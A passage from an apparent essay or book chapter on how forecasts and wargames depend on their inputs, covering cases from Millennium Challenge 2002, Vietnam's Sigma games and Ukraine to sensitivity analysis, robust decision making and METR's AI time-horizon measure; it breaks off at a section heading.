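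The inputs favoured Blue. Red had only weapons that such a country might have in 2007, while Blue also had some that the Pentagon didn't expect to field until well after then, including an airborne laser. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, had faced this problem in an exercise the previous year. The controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. Van Riper complained, and the command promised him an honest contest in 2002. Its head, General Buck Kernan, told reporters that the exercise would be "free play" and that Red could win, according to an *Army Times* report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

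Blue began with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first. When the American fleet came within range, he fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. Washingtonian's *The Power of Wargaming* adds that he passed his orders by motorcycle courier and signal lamp, which Blue had not thought to watch for. Within about ten minutes, 19 American ships had sunk in the simulation, including the carrier. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the number at 16.

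Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. Live troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. He said later that he hadn't had much choice. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog, argues that large exercises are meant to test ideas and train people, so if a surprise would end one early, it makes sense to learn from the surprise, reset and carry on.

There was a good case for refloating the ships. Everybody had already seen the result of the first attack, and the rest of the exercise could still show whether Blue could land its troops if the fleet survived. The blog also notes that a real carrier group can move freely and hide, which is harder in an exercise. The simulation may therefore have sunk too many ships.

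The later limits on Red are harder to defend. Van Riper was preparing to shoot down Blue's V-22 transport aircraft, which are easy to see on radar. The controllers forbade him to fire at them and told him to put his air defences out in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Some of the defences survived, and the controllers then forbade him to fire on the troops as they parachuted in. With these orders, the controllers assumed that the landing would succeed instead of testing whether it could succeed against working air defences. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him that the real enemy would never have acted that way. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise.

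Van Riper said publicly that the organisers had scripted the result. Kernan's deputy denied that anybody had rigged the exercise, and officials announced that it had validated all 11 of its main concepts. The command's own report, which the public didn't see for years, mostly supports Van Riper. It says the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

Van Riper wasn't neutral either. He thought the new concepts were dangerous and, according to Zenko, set out to win to show this. But a commander who wants a plan to fail is well suited to test it, as long as the umpires don't also want it to fail. Kernan and his staff wanted the concepts to pass, which was a problem because they ran the test.

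The effect on later decisions is unclear. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, took his defeat seriously and later set up at least 20 teams to think like an enemy. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) quotes Nate Jones, a fellow at the Archive, who thinks the findings foreshadowed the problems American forces met in Iraq from 2003. This seems true only in the general sense that the exercise showed an enemy with simple weapons might do something Blue hadn't prepared for. Iraq didn't sink any American ships, and planners can learn little about how an insurgency will go from an attack on a fleet.

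### Ascher and assumption drag

Civilian forecasters also keep assumptions for too long. Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American trends in population, economics, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on its method. An elaborate model with an outdated birth rate will go wrong in much the same way as a pencil calculation with that rate, because both work out what follows from the same assumption. Ascher called the reliance on outdated assumptions "assumption drag".

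US births fell to about 2.3 million in 1933, and demographers assumed that families would keep getting smaller. Births then rose to 3.1 million in 1943 and 3.8 million in 1947, but the middle version of the Census Bureau's 1947 forecast still had the population peaking at about 165 million around 1990. The population passed 165 million in 1955 and was about 249 million in 1990, so the forecast was a third too low.

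The demographers had some reason to wait. Many couples had put off having children during the Depression and the war, and if they were only catching up, births would soon fall again. A few years of data could not show whether people were having children later or having more of them. The forecasters could have published one projection for each explanation and dropped one once the data could distinguish them. That is easier with a simple method than with a model that takes two years to rebuild, which is one practical reason to care less about how sophisticated a model is.

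Ascher's finding has two limits. Forecasters with newer assumptions usually forecast over a shorter period too, which leaves less time for anything to go wrong, and the two effects are difficult to separate. His core assumptions also include structural ones, such as the idea that a trend will continue, and not just baseline inputs. The demographers of 1947, for example, knew the current population well but were wrong about how it would grow.

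### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In 2010, its main scenario projected about 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world reached that level around the beginning of 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

The IEA's forecast was too low because it assumed that growth was about to level off, not because of its starting value. The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2009, so it would need to add about 10 a year to reach 180 by the end of 2024. That looked like a reasonable increase, since installers had added about 7 gigawatts in 2009. But they added about 17 in 2010, the year the scenario came out. Later editions started from newer, higher totals but kept the same assumption. For years their main scenarios held annual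 additions roughly flat, while real additions rose to about 400 gigawatts in 2023.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are conditional projections. The main one shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced. Governments later adopted stronger ones, such as the national subsidised price for solar power that China introduced in 2011. This defence is fair for one scenario that turned out too low, but less convincing for a long series of them, because after the first few misses the agency could have expected governments to keep strengthening their policies.

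As well as the changes in policy, the price of solar panels fell by about 80% between 2009 and 2015. Subsidies contributed to this by increasing production, but the IEA has to estimate future prices even when it holds policies fixed. If a scenario has the right policies but the wrong prices, the assumption of fixed policies doesn't excuse the error.

The agency also publishes five-year outlooks that it calls forecasts, so the defence that scenarios are conditional doesn't apply to them. In 2022 it raised its forecast of growth in renewable power by almost 30% from the previous year's, its largest increase up to then. Part of the increase was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had pushed governments to replace Russian gas, so this revision alone can't show how much assumption drag there was.

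Forecasters should not always extend exponential growth, since CDC made that error with Ebola. In both cases, the useful warning was that several forecasts in a row missed in the same direction.

### The Sigma games

A game can also give a good warning that nobody acts on. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran Sigma, a series of political and military games about Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that American bombing kept leading to a long and costly war, even as the scenarios, rules and players changed. A Horse of Peas' *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes H. R. McMaster, a general and historian, on two games in 1964. By his account, the simulated fighting ended after five years with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam. The United States had nearly that many there by the end of 1967.

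The results depended heavily on one input, what North Vietnam's leaders wanted. In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that a threat to bomb the North's factories would make its leaders call off the war in the South, because Ho Chi Minh now had too much industry to lose. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how a small group of officials led by Robert Johnson studied this idea and rejected it. They believed that the North cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its industry, and would escalate in response.

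In April, the first of the year's Sigma games went much as the group had expected. The American team bombed the North, which took heavy damage but kept increasing the pressure on the South. The game ended without a winner, and the Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

The players who represented the North were roughly right about its aims, which explains much of the games' success. Their shared view also makes the repeated results less independent than they look. Intelligence officers played on several teams in April, and their agencies already doubted that bombing would work, so a sceptic could say that the game's result only reflected that assumption. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said that somebody had rigged the game.

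The best answer to LeMay is a later game. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam that summer. Wheeler was one of America's most senior officers and had no obvious reason to favour the intelligence agencies' view, but he didn't give in to the bombing either.

Some of the other inputs were poor. After the April game, two CIA officers who had taken part complained about the "facile assumptions" of players who thought bombing would make the North give up, and thought the game had seriously underestimated the effect of American and world opinion. Accounts that treat the series as a prophecy tend to leave out that one of the 1966 games started from the idea that the war was dwindling towards a communist defeat. The Hoover Institution, which has many of the records, says that the games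 predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang. In the second 1964 game, the proposal to bring in American infantry came on 26 February 1965, and the Marines landed on 8 March. The ten-day gap is impressively small, but one date out of a long scenario can be close by luck.

It isn't clear whether President Johnson saw the results. Robert Johnson, who was not related to him, thought the president probably had. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went further than Defense Secretary McNamara, who disliked the games for putting human emotions above calculations of damage. Other officials did use the games. In 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, asked his superior why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that such attacks didn't work.

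Showing the president the results might not have changed the decision. Robert Johnson recalled that policymakers felt they had no alternative, because they expected a negotiated settlement to end in a communist takeover. American policy was based on the assumption that if South Vietnam fell, most of Southeast Asia would become communist or come to terms with communism. An official who believed this could accept that bombing would probably fail and still want to try it. The 1964 games mainly tested the bombing, but the assumption about the rest of the region probably mattered more to the decision. That assumption turned out to be mostly wrong. After 1975 Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia had communist governments, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not.

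### Two games about Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of the first days of such a war. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022), in *The Wargame Before the War*, compare the game with the real fighting up to about the fifth day. They ran the game and played the two sides, so they were judging their own work.

The Russian players attacked along most of the routes that the real army took, and advanced fastest out of Crimea, as the real army did. They also held back much of their firepower in the hope of a quick surrender. When the game ended, Ukraine's defences north of Kyiv had not broken, whereas some American officials had expected Kyiv to fall within days of a real invasion. The starting positions probably explain much of the game's success in predicting the routes. The Russian build-up was visible before the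 invasion, and the roads, rivers and cities limited the sensible ways to attack.

The game was badly wrong about the air war. The Russian players virtually wiped out Ukraine's air force by the third day, losing 30 to 40 aircraft. In reality, Ukraine's air force was still flying on the fifth day and continued to fly afterwards. Lacey and colleagues say that the number of Russian strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same in the game as in the war, but the players aimed all of theirs at aircraft and air defences, while the real Russian forces spread theirs over many kinds of target. Ukraine had also moved many of its aircraft and mobile launchers shortly before the attack, so a more concentrated strike might have missed them too.

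Lacey and colleagues write that little in the war surprised them, because almost all of it had either happened in the game or come up in the players' discussions. The discussion test is very easy to pass, because players raise many possibilities in four days.

The same team played a second game about a month into the war and caught one of their own false assumptions. The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) explains that they began by expecting Russia to wear down the Ukrainian army within four months and occupy the whole country, so they planned to spend most of the game on resistance to the occupation. When they played through the summer's fighting, they found that Russia didn't have the forces to conquer the country, so they dropped the occupation and kept playing the war.

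They could change course easily because they had no troops waiting for a landing and nobody had told Congress or the press what the game would prove. To do the same, Kernan would have had to waste a live exercise that had taken two years to prepare, and Ugaki would have had to tell Yamamoto, a month before the fleet sailed, that the plan needed more work.

The team reached this result even though another of their inputs favoured Russia. To save time, they assumed that Mariupol, Sumy and Konotop would soon fall, but only Mariupol did. When players reach a conclusion despite an error that worked against it, correcting the error strengthens the conclusion. This also applies to Paulus's games before the invasion of the Soviet Union.

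The forecast for the rest of the year was partly right. The players expected a stalemate with very heavy losses, and Russia did fail to take Kyiv, Kharkiv or Odesa. But they predicted that the Russians would still be fighting for Kyiv in December, whereas the real army left the area in early April. They also judged Ukraine too weak to retake its lost territory. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of what it had lost in the Kharkiv region, where Russia had moved troops away to reinforce the south, and in November it recaptured the city of Kherson.

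## Ways to test how far a result depends on its inputs

Lacey and colleagues would have had to replay their long-war game with a stronger Ukrainian army to learn how much their forecast depended on their low opinion of that army. Sensitivity analysis is a systematic way to study how a result changes when its inputs change. Computer models are much easier to rerun than games, so the two need different methods.

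### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, rerun the model, then restore that input before changing the next. Suppose the siege staff thinks each of its three inputs could be up to 20% too high or too low. The town falls if the garrison loses 1,500 people before relief arrives.

| Test | Attackers | Daily casualties per 1,000 attackers | Days until relief | Casualties | Result |
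|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,200 | Holds |
| More attackers | 7,200 | 20 | 10 | 1,440 | Holds |
| Deadlier attackers | 6,000 | 24 | 10 | 1,440 | Holds |
| Later relief | 6,000 | 20 | 12 | 1,440 | Holds |
| More and deadlier attackers | 7,200 | 24 | 10 | 1,728 | Falls |

The town falls if any two of the inputs are 20% worse than expected. A staff that changes only one input at a time will miss this and may call the result safe, because the town holds in every run. If the staff instead spreads its runs evenly over all the combinations within the three ranges, the town falls in about 12% of runs.

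A test that changes one input at a time can miss an effect completely when an outcome needs two conditions and the baseline has neither. Suppose a ship sinks only if its hull leaks and its pumps fail. If the baseline has a sound hull and working pumps, neither a leak alone nor a pump failure alone sinks the ship, so the test shows no effect for either. Biddle's experiments with 73 Easting came close to this, since correcting one Iraqi mistake barely changed American losses. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs.

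Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how little of the range of possibilities these tests explore. Rescale every input so that its range runs from −½ to ½, with the baseline at zero. The possible combinations of two inputs then form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of ten form a ten-dimensional cube, each with a volume of 1. A one-at-a-time test moves from the centre along one axis, so it never gets more than ½ away. All its points lie inside a ball that touches the faces of the cube but doesn't reach the corners. The volume of that ball in *n* dimensions is

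*V* = π^(*n*/2) / (2^*n* × Γ(*n*/2 + 1)),

where Γ is an extension of the factorial, and Γ(6) is 5!, or 120. The ball fills 79% of the square and 52% of the cube. With ten inputs it fills π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%. Even this overstates what the test can explore, because its points lie only on ten lines through the centre.

How much of the space a test leaves out doesn't determine how wrong its answer is. If the effects of the inputs add up, runs along the ten lines are enough to work out the result anywhere in the cube. But most models aren't so simple. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only about 7% had clearly linear models, for which one-at-a-time tests are adequate. Yet 34% of the papers used such tests. Another 41% varied inputs together, and the rest had an unclear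 method or no sensitivity analysis. UABDivulga's much worse figure, that 96% of sensitivity analyses were deficient in 2014, comes from a keyword search, which probably missed papers that varied inputs together without naming a standard technique.

Modellers have reasons to prefer the simpler test of changing one input at a time. They know what caused any change in the result, and the model is less likely to crash than when many inputs change at once, although those crashes help to find programming errors. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that modellers also avoid varying everything together because it may show that a project could bring either large gains or large losses, which its sponsor may not want to hear.

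### Sobol indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol′ developed a way to vary all the inputs together and still measure the importance of each. It divides up the variance of the result, using the same law of total variance that separated luck from uncertainty about Red's strength. The first-order index of an input *X*ᵢ is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*).

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of *X*ᵢ. The total index is

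*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

This is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except *X*ᵢ. It includes the input's own effect and all its interactions with other inputs.

The two indices can differ by the largest possible amount. Let *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, where the inputs are independent and each has an average of zero. For example, *X*₁ could be the number of shares a trader holds (negative for a bet that the price will fall), *X*₂ the change in price, and *Y* the profit. If the inputs have variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of *Y* is σ₁²σ₂².

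If the analyst learns *X*₁, the expected profit is *X*₁ × E[*X*₂], which is zero for any number of shares. E[*Y* | *X*₁] never varies, so *S*₁ = 0. If the analyst learns *X*₂ instead, the remaining variance is *X*₂²σ₁². Its average is σ₂²σ₁², the whole variance of *Y*, so *T*₁ = 1. By the same reasoning, *S*₂ = 0 and *T*₂ = 1.

All the variance in profit comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Someone who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters. Changing one input at a time from a baseline of zero would also show no effect, because the other input would still be zero and so would their product.

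In the siege, the importance of interactions depends on which result the staff analyzes. If each of the three inputs has a range of 20% and every value is equally likely, each input has a first-order index of about 0.33 for the number of casualties, and interactions account for only about 1% of the variance. For whether the town falls, each first-order index is only about 0.14, and interactions account for nearly 60% of the variance. Interactions matter more here because the town falls only past a threshold, so an error in one input changes the outcome only if the others are already bad enough. A staff should run the analysis on the result that matters to its decision.

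The two indices also have different practical uses. A high first-order index identifies an input worth measuring better. A total index near zero means that the analyst can fix the input anywhere in its range with little effect. Sobol′ (2001) gives an example with eight inputs in which two have first-order indices of 0.329 and their interaction adds 0.110, so together they account for 77% of the variance. The other six have first-order indices of 0.021 each, so a researcher with a limited budget should spend it on measuring the first two.

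A common method of estimating the indices needs *N* × (*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is often in the hundreds or thousands. With ten inputs and *N* = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. A spreadsheet can do this quickly, but a simulation that takes six hours per run would need more than eight years on one computer.

### Guessed ranges and linked inputs

The indices also depend on the ranges, which are themselves guesses. Suppose the siege staff loses confidence in its scouts and doubles the range for the number of attackers, from ±20% to ±40%. The first-order index for attackers then rises from 0.33 to 0.65, and each of the others falls to 0.16, even though nothing about the siege has changed.

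Saltelli and colleagues repeat the economist Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the result falls in a more desirable range. They want auditors to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. Analysts can also repeat the calculation with several sets of ranges and report whether the ranking of the inputs changes. This shows readers how much depends on the choice of ranges, though not which ranges are right.

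Errors in different inputs may also be linked, as when an anxious staff overestimates all of them. If all three siege inputs are always wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, the town falls in about 31% of cases instead of 12%.

Links like these distort the Sobol indices. If *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, where each input has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, each first-order index is 0.9 and each total index is only 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, so they can't be separate shares of the variance. The total indices are low because knowing one input reveals most of the information about the other. An analyst who fixed both inputs because of their low total indices would remove all the uncertainty from the result. Treating linked inputs as one group with a single index is safer, although it doesn't show which input in the group to investigate.

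### Switching values

Analysts can put off choosing a range for an input by calculating its switching value, the value at which the conclusion or decision changes. In the siege, the town falls at 7,500 attackers, at 25 daily casualties per thousand attackers, or if relief takes 12.5 days. Somebody still has to judge whether the switching value is plausible, but an intelligence officer may find it easier to say whether there could be 7,500 attackers than to estimate the probability of every possible number.

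These values assume that the other inputs stay at the baseline, so, like a one-at-a-time test, they miss the effect of inputs changing together. If every thousand attackers cause 24 casualties a day, the switching value for attackers drops from 7,500 to 6,250. At 30 casualties it is 5,000, which is below the staff's estimate of the number already outside the town. The staff could show its commander a graph of the two inputs instead of a single number, with a line separating the combinations in which the town holds from those in which it falls.

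Historical cases can give a rough idea of a switching value. If the account of Paulus's games is right, the switching value for a quick German victory was at most 12% above the original count of Soviet divisions. The British decision to evacuate children in 1939 probably had a much wider margin, with a switching value far below the planners' estimate of deaths per ton of bombs.

### A base of sand

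All these tests depend on the model including whatever could change the answer. Davis and Blumenthal doubted that American combat models did. In a 1991 critique, they wrote that many of the models stood on "a base of sand" and that the Pentagon's approach to them was "fatally flawed". The critique grew out of a December 1989 workshop with scientists from RAND and two other research laboratories, all of whom had built and used military models.

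They argued that the Pentagon spent a lot on orders of battle but little on checking its assumptions about how combat works. Many simulations calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes in a database. These simulations also understated the effect of surprise and fast manoeuvre. Officers who trained on them wrongly concluded that an attack would fail without a large advantage in numbers. Varying the hit rate of every tank would not have exposed this error, because every run would still have understated the effect of surprise.

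The way organisations chose models helped such errors persist. According to Davis and Blumenthal, a military organisation might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Sponsors also preferred detailed models, even when nobody had good data for the extra inputs. Some of these models predicted losses far higher than any in history.

The models sometimes failed when officials needed them. In 1989, NATO was considering deep cuts and wanted to know how few divisions could still cover the front. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the analysts who presented them did not at first mention the uncertainty or the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on the Iraqis in Kuwait, most available models dealt with defending against an attack.

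Davis and Blumenthal drew most of their examples from their own experience and admitted that readers might accuse them of polemic. They did not try to count sound models, so their paper is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it did. Some of the errors they describe underrated Soviet forces, and others overrated them. Games made Soviet units advance too slowly, while NATO expected Soviet reserves to join an attack sooner than they could.

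### Exploring many futures

In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes, another RAND researcher, proposed exploratory modelling as a different way to use models that nobody can fully test. He contrasted it with consolidative modelling, which combines everything known about a system into a model that serves as a substitute for it. That works when engineers can test the model against the real system. In exploratory modelling, each run shows only what would follow from one set of guesses. The analyst lists the uncertain inputs and, where possible, rival structures for the model, runs many combinations, and then looks for conclusions that hold across most of the runs or for cases in which a plan fails.

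Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999), in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, applied this approach to quickly stopping an armoured invasion, mainly with missiles and aircraft. They proposed using simple models to explore a wide range of circumstances and detailed ones to study the most important cases. They also wanted the Pentagon to give higher priority to having high confidence of success under many different assumptions than to finding the cheapest way to succeed under standard ones.

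Davis and colleagues concluded that an early halt was very difficult but possible in some circumstances, and that slowing the enemy's advance was critical. They also warned against exploring only the bad possibilities, advice that would have helped most forecasters of the Gulf War. An analyst who ignores the chance that the enemy will fight poorly will underestimate what a defence can achieve.

Robust decision making turns this kind of exploration into a procedure for choosing a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes described an early version in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It usually goes like this:

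1. The people making the decision list their options, the inputs they are unsure of and the results they care about. Analysts supply one or more models that connect them.
2. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs.
3. For each combination, they calculate an option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option for that combination.
4. They look for the conditions under which a promising option does badly.
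5. They change the option to deal with those conditions, or add a new one, and repeat the process.

Suppose the siege commander can stay or break out, and wants to save as many of the garrison as possible. Against 6,000 attackers, staying saves 1,800 people and breaking out saves 1,400. Against 9,000, staying saves no one because the town falls and the garrison is captured, while breaking out still saves 1,000. Staying therefore has a regret of zero against 6,000 attackers and 1,000 against 9,000, while breaking out has a regret of 400 against 6,000 and zero against 9,000. A commander who wants to limit the worst regret should break out, even though staying is better under the baseline inputs.

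This comparison works without a probability, but it can also show which probability would change the decision. If the commander cares only about the average number saved, breaking out is better once the chance of 9,000 attackers exceeds about 29%. That 29% is another switching value, and the staff can discuss whether the chance is above or below it without agreeing on an exact number.

The fourth step is scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert explain in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). A computer searches the runs for a set of conditions that contains many failures and few successes. Coverage is the share of all failures that meet the conditions, and density is the share of failures among the runs that meet them. Raising one usually lowers the other, and the conditions also have to be simple enough for people to use.

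In the siege, the town falls in about 120 of every 1,000 evenly spread runs. A good set of conditions for identifying those runs is that all three inputs are worse than the baseline. About 125 runs meet these conditions, and the town falls in 91 of them. That is 73% of the runs that meet the conditions (the density) and 76% of all the runs in which the town falls (the coverage). The commander now knows to watch for signs that the staff was a little too optimistic about all three inputs. But the town's chance of falling would be 12% only if every combination of inputs were equally likely.

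Lempert and David Groves used the method to examine a Southern California water agency's long-term plan. They found that the plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: much less rain fell, climate change reduced imported water more than the agency expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. An analysis that changed one condition at a time could easily have missed this combination.

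In robust decision making, somebody still has to choose the range of values for each input. One far-fetched combination of inputs can determine an option's worst regret and lead to an expensive precaution, while a range that is too narrow leaves out a real danger. But the method identifies the conditions that affect the choice, so people can argue about those instead of every input.

### Excursions in a Taiwan game

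Wargamers can't repeat a game thousands of times, so they choose a few excursions, or variations on the main scenario. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, was unusually thorough and played the same game 24 times, as described in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. In the game, China tries to invade Taiwan in 2026, and the players command the two sides' forces. To make the results easier to compare, the designers used fixed rules, with values based on past operations and weapons data. For example, they estimated how quickly China could land troops partly from the landings in Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands.

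In most plays, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The excursions showed what this result depended on. When the United States stayed out, China won. The United States also needed to use bases in Japan, because American fighters could do little without them. Another important input was whether a common American air-launched missile, the JASSM-ER, could hit ships. If it couldn't, the United States had to rely on a much smaller stock of specialised anti-ship missiles, which ran out within about a week.

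Two of these inputs are political, and more accurate hit rates wouldn't make them more certain. The Pentagon can test the third, which is a fact about a weapon. The excursions therefore helped show which uncertainties officials could reduce through research and which depended on diplomacy or a president's choice.

Even 24 plays cover few of the possibilities, since ten inputs with two values each have 1,024 combinations. When only one or two plays test a change, any difference in the outcome might come from the players' choices or the dice. This is a bigger concern for a change in a missile's performance than for the excursion without American forces, since nobody would expect luck to make up for their absence.

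The 24 plays also share most of their rules and data. If the rules overestimate how many missiles get through a Chinese ship's defences, that error helps the Americans in every play. CSIS published its assumptions, so other analysts can at least find and dispute such inputs.

### Randomising a game's inputs

Researchers can account for differences between players by giving many teams the same game and randomly assigning some of the inputs. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised a US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

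The Americans had a new AI weapon that could choose targets and fire by itself. Each team read one of four briefings, which varied whether the weapon's accuracy was high or low and whether the crew's training with it was high or low. The team then recommended when the ships should fire and how much to let the weapon do. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had killed or injured Chinese militia. The researchers then randomly told each team that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo, and the team recommended a response.

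China's attitude had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing one play of the game with another, because each group should have roughly the same mix of cautious and aggressive players.

The lack of a detected effect is weaker evidence that accuracy doesn't matter than it may seem. If about 24 teams receive each level of accuracy and half of all teams would normally choose some action, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 28 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a fairly large effect on that action. In an earlier version, with 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was not statistically significant and did not hold up in the larger sample. Many professional wargames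 have fewer than 21 teams, so designers should be careful about explaining small differences between teams.

The experiment also measured the effect on advice, not on the outcome of a battle. Every team got the same misfire whatever its briefing said about the weapon's accuracy, and accuracy could matter a great deal in a real fight even if advisers ignore it. The result is most useful to designers of games about crisis decisions, who should probably worry more about how the briefing describes China's intentions than about a weapon's exact performance.

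Language models could let researchers run a wargame many more times. Lamparth and colleagues used OpenAI models to simulate whole teams of players, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, but the more capable GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for only 9. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. These are old models, and newer ones may imitate people better. But if the players' descriptions don't affect the simulated choices, thousands of extra games will mostly measure the model's own tendencies more precisely.

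### Checking assumptions on paper

Many forecasts rest only on an analyst's reasoning, with no model or game behind them. American intelligence analysts test these with a key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes. The analysts write down their conclusion and list everything that has to be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. They ask why they believe each assumption, whether it might have been true once but not now, and what evidence would undermine it. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion needs and consider how it would change if each one were false.

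The primer illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who drove a white van. The police eventually arrested a black army veteran and a teenager, who were travelling in a blue car. Some witness accounts supported the van, but white vans are common, and treating it as only a possibility might have encouraged people to report other vehicles.

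James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a similar method for plans, which Dewar sets out in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (something plausible could make them fail in time to matter). For each of these, they choose signposts, events that would warn them the assumption may be failing. They also plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

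Japan's plan for Midway shows how these parts fit together. The plan depended on the American carriers staying in Hawaii until the attack began, and this assumption was vulnerable because the Americans might learn of the plan. The flying boats and submarines were meant to provide signposts, and Nagumo's orders to keep torpedo bombers armed to attack ships were a hedge. Changing the naval code earlier would have been a good shaping action, but the navy delayed the change until late May. A planner using Dewar's method would have treated the cancelled flight over Pearl Harbor as a reason to keep the hedge.

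Such a method is easy to apply once the dangerous assumption is known, but there is much less evidence that it helps people find that assumption beforehand. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce reported in a 2016 RAND study that American intelligence agencies had not systematically evaluated whether structured techniques like the key assumptions check improved their analysis. The techniques take little effort, though, and a written list of assumptions makes it easier for a newcomer to see what is missing.

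None of these methods can test an assumption that nobody has noticed. The siege staff could try every combination of its three inputs and still not discover that the attackers have heavy guns on the way. An officer from another garrison might think to ask about them, so it helps to let outsiders see the list.

Past errors can also show that something is missing, even if they don't show what. With ranges of 20%, the siege model's casualty estimate has a typical error of about 20%. If the staff's estimates in earlier sieges were typically wrong by 50%, its ranges are too narrow or its model leaves out something important. The staff can widen its forecast to match that record before finding the cause. The wider forecast covers only the kinds of error that affected estimates of past sieges, so it doesn't account for the effects of a weapon that nobody has used before.

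## What AI can already do: errors in the starting point of capability forecasts

Forecasting when AI systems could do a month of skilled work starts with what they can do now. Many forecasters use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025, and some models of future AI progress use it as a baseline input.

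A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. Each AI system then tries every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

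The next step is to find the curve that best predicts the system's successes from the human times:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With the same *h* and a *β* of 1, it would be 3 hours.

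A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

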